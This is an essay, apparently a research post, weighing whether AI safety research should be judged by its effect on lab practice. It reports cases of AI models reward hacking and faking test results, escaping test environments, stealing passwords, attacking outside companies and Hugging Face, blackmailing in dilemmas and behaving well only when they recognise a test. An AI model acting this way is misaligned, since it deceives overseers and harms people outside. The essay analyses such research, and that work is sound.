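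Anthropic does describe trying to stop the cheating itself. In February 2026 it threw away three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after noticing that the model was writing notes to an imagined reviewer and piling on disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. In April it spent about a month with changes frozen to its training environments, the tasks and scoring systems used in reinforcement learning. Staff flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems including reward hacking and broken tasks, and put them back only after repairs. Even so, reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

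Most of this would probably have happened without the November 2025 study. Anthropic had been building tools to catch such behaviour since Claude Sonnet 3.7, which came out nine months before the study. It also had other reasons for the freeze, including its discovery that it had accidentally trained some models on their private reasoning, which might teach them to hide that reasoning. Labs also have a commercial reason to stop coding models from faking test results, because faked results make the product worse. The study may have made the work more urgent.

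Qi and colleagues tested what the clean-up had prevented by training a large model on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, stole passwords and attacked outside companies to get an answer key. It had done none of these things before this training. Yet it seemed well behaved when there was no obvious score to maximize. They consider the experiment a plausible stand-in for a normal training run without Anthropic's precautions. The experiment was probably harsher than such a run, because every environment allowed cheating, whereas Anthropic flagged only a little over a tenth of the environments in its normal mix, some of them for other faults.

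Outside Anthropic, cheating has led to wider misbehaviour less consistently. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the study at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. All four learned to cheat when the prompt described the cheats. When only documents described them, the two Olmo models learned to cheat and the two GPT-OSS models did not. Across the Olmo runs trained on documents, the average rate of misbehaviour was between about 6% and 13%. Most of that came from one test of whether the model would frame a colleague, where rates ranged from 15% to 65%.

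Golechha and colleagues also tried inoculation prompting on one small model. In two of the tests, the model misbehaved most when the prompt permitted or requested cheating, the opposite of what Anthropic had found. But when a reader asked about this, they agreed that the rates were too low and the margins of error too wide to conclude much. Another follow-up, *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found no wider misbehaviour on some of the same tests, but its models rarely managed to cheat, so there was little cheating that could have led to wider misbehaviour.

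Anthropic's own models are larger and trained differently, so these results give it little reason to doubt what it saw in them. Other labs have more reason to doubt Anthropic's finding, and would be wise to repeat the experiment on their own models before changing their training.

### Incidents that became tests

OpenAI's clearest example is a test it built after disclosing, in July 2026, that its models had escaped from a sealed environment during a security evaluation. The incident also involved an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task that it must attempt within set limits. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without safeguards, crossed the limits in 48% of cases, and the newer GPT-6 Astra in none.

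The fall to zero is encouraging, but Sonnet 4.5 also got close to zero on blackmail by training on similar dilemmas. A low score on one test is better evidence if the model also does well in situations its developers did not have in mind.

Anthropic responded similarly to its own incidents. It says its pre-release tests had not revealed the risk of misbehaviour this serious, and that it has added new ones, including a hacking exercise the model cannot solve without going outside the permitted targets. In a simulated version of the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Both labs would have been under pressure to respond to such public failures regardless of what safety researchers were working on.

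### Ranking the evidence of influence

The weakest evidence that research has influenced a lab is a citation or recommendation, because a lab can give either without changing what it does. The evidence here for inoculation prompting is only slightly stronger, in that Anthropic's researchers have tested it as well as recommended it. It is also the case with the strongest ties to researchers outside the labs. Wichers and colleagues, who wrote *Inoculation Prompting*, included MATS scholars and a researcher at Redwood Research, although the project was part of Anthropic's fellowship and also involved Anthropic staff. They credit the name to Tan and colleagues, who were studying the same idea independently, and mention a third group that was applying it during reinforcement learning. Because three groups were working on the idea at once, it would probably have reached Anthropic even if any one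 of them had worked on something else.

A new test is stronger evidence, since the lab has to build it and look at the results. OpenAI and Anthropic both built such tests after their incidents. But a lab can run a test without committing to act on a bad score.

A change in training is even stronger evidence, because it affects the model everywhere people use it and can require the lab's time and computing power. Anthropic's response to the blackmail findings and its repair of training environments both qualify, though outsiders have only the company's account of what it changed. The link to research is much clearer for the blackmail findings, because the researchers who compared the remedies also report that Anthropic adopted them.

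A changed release decision is the strongest evidence that research affected a lab, because labs earn money by releasing models. Constitutional Classifiers come closest to meeting that test. Anthropic had them tested on Opus 4 before releasing the model under a standard that required stronger protections, but it has not said that it would have held the model back without them. Ranking evidence this way also leaves out what would have happened without the research. Anthropic had already committed to some defence against misuse, so the classifiers may have made less difference than the blackmail experiments, which gave the company a reason to move on from a fix it had already put into a released model.

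Outsiders influenced the classifiers. Anthropic says American and British government testers found a range of weaknesses, before and after release, and that their findings helped it strengthen its safeguards. They could do this because Anthropic had signed agreements with them and given them early versions to attack, access that most independent researchers lack.

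## Should the needs of labs guide safety research?

One argument for judging safety research by whether it would change what labs do is that only a lab can retrain its own model, filter its answers or delay its release. A remedy that no lab uses therefore protects nobody directly.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research comes closest to working by this principle. In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Richard Ngo quotes him as saying that he spends most of his time on "relatively cheap interventions that AI companies could implement" and on getting companies to raise their safety budgets a little. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, 2026) quotes him as saying that he used to think preventing misalignment would take some brilliant insight. He now thinks that about 40 known measures, none of which seems that hard, would probably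 remove most of the problem, but he has become much more pessimistic about how many of them companies will bother to implement. If he is right, another measure would help little unless it were cheaper than these, and researchers would do better to make the existing 40 cheaper.

Holden Karnofsky made a similar case in July 2025, in an interview with Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large funder, which had its greatest success in animal welfare by supporting campaigns for companies to buy only cage-free eggs. Companies often agreed after a few protests, whereas in government, people with something to lose fight over every line of a law. He estimates that companies have kept about half of their pledges, maybe more. The campaigns worked only because somebody had first found a change that was cheap for companies and did animals some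 good. He thinks AI safety needs a lot of the same preparatory work.

Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, and he says he is not a neutral party. He also doesn't think low-burden measures are enough. He sees no way to reduce the risk from AI to a low level unless government policy plays an important role.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* comes from Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, which studies what happens inside models. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a model's internal activity into concepts that people can recognise. They measured progress by how accurately the tool reproduced that activity, but found that this was a poor guide to whether it was useful. They learned far more by testing it on specific tasks. For instance, they had expected detectors built with it to work better on unfamiliar data, but this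 was mostly false. They now tie each project to a task that stands in for a real safety problem and that they can measure on today's models.

The main example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's existing tests found no misbehaviour, because the model had become good at recognising tests. When a team led by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic suppressed the internal signal for that recognition, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. Nanda stresses that this simple method worked better than more complex ones.

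That work would do well by the criterion, since it fixed a test Anthropic was using before a release. But Nanda's team asks whether success on the task would convince them that they were closer to their safety goal, not whether a lab would use the result. Like Dane Sherburn's question, theirs is about the researchers' own beliefs. The team also denies changing direction to prove itself useful to Google.

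### When only cautious labs adopt a safeguard

A lab that adopts a costly safeguard may fall behind one that does not. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* (2026) turns this worry into an argument that safety research could make a catastrophe more likely. It has four premises:

1. Labs with more capable AI improve it faster.
2. Cautious labs improve their AI more slowly than reckless ones, because they hold it to higher standards.
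3. Reckless labs are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
4. Without much stronger advocacy and policy work, cautious labs will adopt more of the safeguards that outside researchers recommend.

Good research therefore slows down the labs one would most like to see lead. Investors then move their money to the reckless labs, whose models also help build their successors, and the gap widens. The writer thinks the world is on this path. If safety research were weak, the gap would stay small enough for a lucky breakthrough to close it. The best outcome needs strong research and a government that makes every lab act on it.

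An example with invented numbers shows how much the burden of the safeguard matters. In it, a cautious lab and a reckless lab are racing to build a very powerful system, and the overall risk depends on which finishes first.

| | Chance that the cautious lab wins | Risk if it wins | Risk if the reckless lab wins | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new safeguard | 50% | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Costly safeguard, cautious lab only | 30% | 5% | 30% | 22.5% |
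| Cheap safeguard, cautious lab only | 48% | 5% | 30% | 18% |
| Both labs adopt the safeguard | 50% | 5% | 25% | 15% |

The burdensome safeguard halves the danger from the cautious lab's own system but makes the world less safe overall, because it lowers that lab's chance of winning. With these numbers, it improves safety only if the cautious lab keeps at least a 40% chance of winning. The light safeguard helps even if the reckless lab ignores it, and the reckless lab is more likely to adopt it because the burden is small.

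Safeguards can become cheap to run. For example, the redesigned version of Anthropic's jailbreak filters needs far less computing power than the original. Some safety work, such as stopping coding models from faking test results, also brings labs enough commercial benefit to cover its cost.

The writer concedes that the premise about speed may be the weakest, and that cheaper safety tests might not slow anyone down. The main example given for it, the US government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, has little to do with adopting outside research. The designation stops federal contractors from using Anthropic's products, and the writer links it to a dispute with the Department of Defense and to the cost of turning down profitable contracts. The writer also accepts that the top labs still have similar capabilities despite their different attitudes to safety.

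Even so, labs do face competitive pressure. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Joe Benton (2026) says that this pressure pushes every frontier lab to underinvest in safety because falling behind would hurt it too much. Someone applying the criterion should therefore ask which labs would adopt a result and how much it would slow them down. A result that only the most careful lab would adopt, and that would slow it down a lot, could pass the test as usually stated and still do harm.

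### Safety work as a reason to keep scaling

Research that labs want may also help them build more powerful models. Remmelt Ellen made this argument in early 2024 in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, saying that methods for inspecting and aligning models help engineers turn those models into products. Ellen also argues that looking serious about safety helps a lab recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and attract customers, and calls this safety-washing.

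RLHF is an awkward case for this criterion. Researchers intended it to align models, but it also made chatbots possible, and the profits from chatbots paid for further work on capabilities. Few pieces of safety research have changed lab practice more, but *On closed-door AI safety research* (2025) points out that people still disagree about whether its overall effect was good.

Research meets the criterion as long as it would lead a lab to do something differently. This includes a safeguard that makes a planned release safer and one that allows a release the lab would otherwise have held back. In the second case, the release should be compared with waiting, which might have been safer. This matters most when a lab has promised not to go ahead without a safeguard, which is also when its needs are easiest to identify.

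Most of the replies to Ellen were about careers. An 80,000 Hours staff member wrote that working at a lab can be the best step for some people, even in a role unrelated to safety. Another commenter argued that if safety-minded people refuse these jobs, less skilled and less concerned people will take them, and safety-washing will continue, only slightly less effectively. This argument defends safety research better against the complaint about publicity than against the complaint about products, because a lab with dozens of safety papers loses little publicity if one researcher works on something else, but it might have to wait for a safeguard that only a few people know how to build.

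Ellen's argument goes too far if taken to its limit. Every repair makes the next model a little easier to release, so her argument would imply that nobody should repair anything until they can repair everything. Whether a particular repair is worth making depends on how much danger it removes and whether the lab would have stopped without it.

In an October open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio (2026) writes that safety efforts inside the companies are not slowing the race enough, because they sometimes conflict with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He grants that people at labs have far more information and resources than the public, and says he is not judging those who stay.

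Bengio wants safety researchers to help build an alternative to the frontier labs' AI. He founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to design AI that will not scheme and will respect human safety instructions, and he says Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to the work. He is recruiting, so he has a stake in the argument, as Karnofsky does on the other side. A project like LawZero does badly by the criterion unless existing labs copy its methods, but Bengio is betting that AI safety need not depend on what those labs are willing to adopt.

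Karnofsky had rejected a similar argument a year earlier. If everyone who thinks AI is very dangerous stayed away from AI companies, he expected progress to slow only slightly, because the remaining players want to win and would take up the investment and much of the talent. He would welcome a slower pace but thinks this would be a bad trade. His estimate is a guess about how many people would leave and how easily labs could replace them. It also has little bearing on outsiders, who can choose whether to study a lab's problems without joining or leaving it.

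### Choosing research without seeing inside the labs

Outsiders who want to follow the criterion need to know what labs already do, and labs keep some of that private. *On closed-door AI safety research*, written by a MATS fellow, draws on published remarks and answers from current and former lab staff. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished. He mainly meant work on practical risks such as hate speech and help with weapons. Leo Gao of OpenAI said that the company publishes most of its research on existential risk, but Steven Adler, a former employee, remembered pushback on several projects that would have drawn attention to such risks.

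The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Two Anthropic researchers described a freer system in which teams weigh how useful publishing would be against the effort it takes, though some work goes unpublished.

The writer thinks most of the unpublished work probably stays unpublished for ordinary reasons such as lack of time, but that worse motives are possible. A lab might hide a safeguard that improves its product so that rivals can't copy it. That would make it less likely that commercially useful safeguards spread by themselves. Or a lab might have found a safeguard that works but costs too much, and fear criticism for not using it. The writer has no proof that any lab has acted on these motives.

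Secrecy at labs can lead outside researchers to spend months on something a lab has already finished, or to neglect an important problem because they assume a lab is working on it. A former OpenAI employee said that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally", which is some help, but only to researchers with the right contacts.

Even a published safeguard may not be in use where it matters. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) reports a warning from researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning that labs have often not deployed safeguards on the models they run internally. An outsider who improved such a safeguard might not know whether labs had left it out because of its cost or through neglect.

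Researchers outside the labs can still estimate what would change a lab's practice. They can learn what one lab would find useful from Anthropic's published list of research directions, and they can ask people at other labs. They can also choose problems that would matter whatever the labs are doing, and discount a project's value by the chance that a lab already has the answer. But people inside labs can make better estimates, so in practice the criterion gives insiders more say over which questions outsiders study. This is a problem for questions a lab would rather not have answered, such as whether it follows its own safety policy.

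Better access to labs' models and results would help outside researchers. Vladimir Necula's *The Missing Feedback Loop in AI Safety Research* (2026) proposes that labs routinely report what happens when they try outsiders' methods on their own models. Researchers would then learn whether their methods work on those models, and this would be less demanding for labs than opening the models to everyone. Apollo Research, a professional evaluator, wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outside tests have usually come just before release, too late to catch problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose earlier in development.

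OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman had pledged in September. The arrangement may do little to help most independent researchers unless the assessors can publish enough of what they learn to show which problems remain unsolved.

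### Research for governments, and research with no use yet

Segerie doubts that labs are short of research. SaferAI, which rates how companies handle AI risk, gives Anthropic the highest score, 35%. A company that copied the best practices of each of its competitors would score 59%. Getting from 35% to 59% therefore depends more on willingness to adopt existing practices than on new discoveries. But the remaining 41 points are for things that no company does well, and some of those may still need research.

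Segerie concludes that extra effort does more good in advocacy, but warns of possible personal bias after two years running a think tank that does this work. Segerie also cites Ryan Greenblatt's rough estimate that the risk of an AI takeover would be about 45% if only a handful of people at each company were trying to implement safety measures, and about 7% under a strong international agreement. Greenblatt now expects a smaller reduction.

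A supporter of the criterion can answer that a law may count for more than a voluntary change, because it also binds labs that would never have volunteered. In the race example, overall risk is lowest when both labs adopt the safeguard, and if the safeguard is expensive, a law is the most likely way to get both to adopt it. The argument that model organisms help with coordination relies on the same kind of outside pressure.

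Benton's move from Anthropic to METR follows this reasoning. Benton thinks the technical means of restraining AI progress are achievable, but doubts that the political will can develop while people outside the companies cannot see what is going on. Research that measures how fast AI is improving, or records an accident, might not change any lab's plans for years but still help make a law possible.

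If indirect effects count, however, the criterion is little help in choosing between studies, because almost any study could influence a government one day. It is more useful if researchers have to say who would use the result, what that person could make a lab do, and how likely each step is. A study meant to inform a bill already before a legislature could then do well, while one that might generally raise awareness would usually do badly. That may be unfair to the second study. Segerie argues that policymakers need to hear the same message many times from different people, in which case no single report would get the credit.

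Basic science is harder to judge by what labs need. Commenting on the work of Nanda's team, Ngo argues that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, least of all before they had the theories. Ngo also fears that a generation of safety researchers has settled for small improvements and no longer tries to understand intelligence well enough to solve the problem, but later clarified that this concern was mainly about other parts of the field.

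Newton and Darwin are favourable examples of curiosity-driven research, since nobody remembers the people whose curiosity led nowhere. One commenter objected that curiosity drove much of the AI progress that now worries people. Others thought that small improvements could greatly reduce the risk, and that most progress happens that way.

Nanda's team accepts that Ngo's side may be right about breakthroughs and wants some of the field to do undirected work. But they think researchers already do too much of it relative to its value, because many of them enjoy it most. They advise researchers to explore freely for a fixed period, often about two weeks, and then look for a task, planned or not, on which their insight makes a difference. Researchers can extend the period, but if they still haven't found such a task by the end of it, the team thinks they should usually move on.

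Lindsey's team is less strict. They start with an interesting question or some odd behaviour and experiment until they understand it. They find objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help along the way. The team repaired Anthropic's audit of Sonnet 4.5, so researchers who work this way can produce results a lab needs. But they had the lab's own model to explore and colleagues who needed the answer, which most curious researchers lack.
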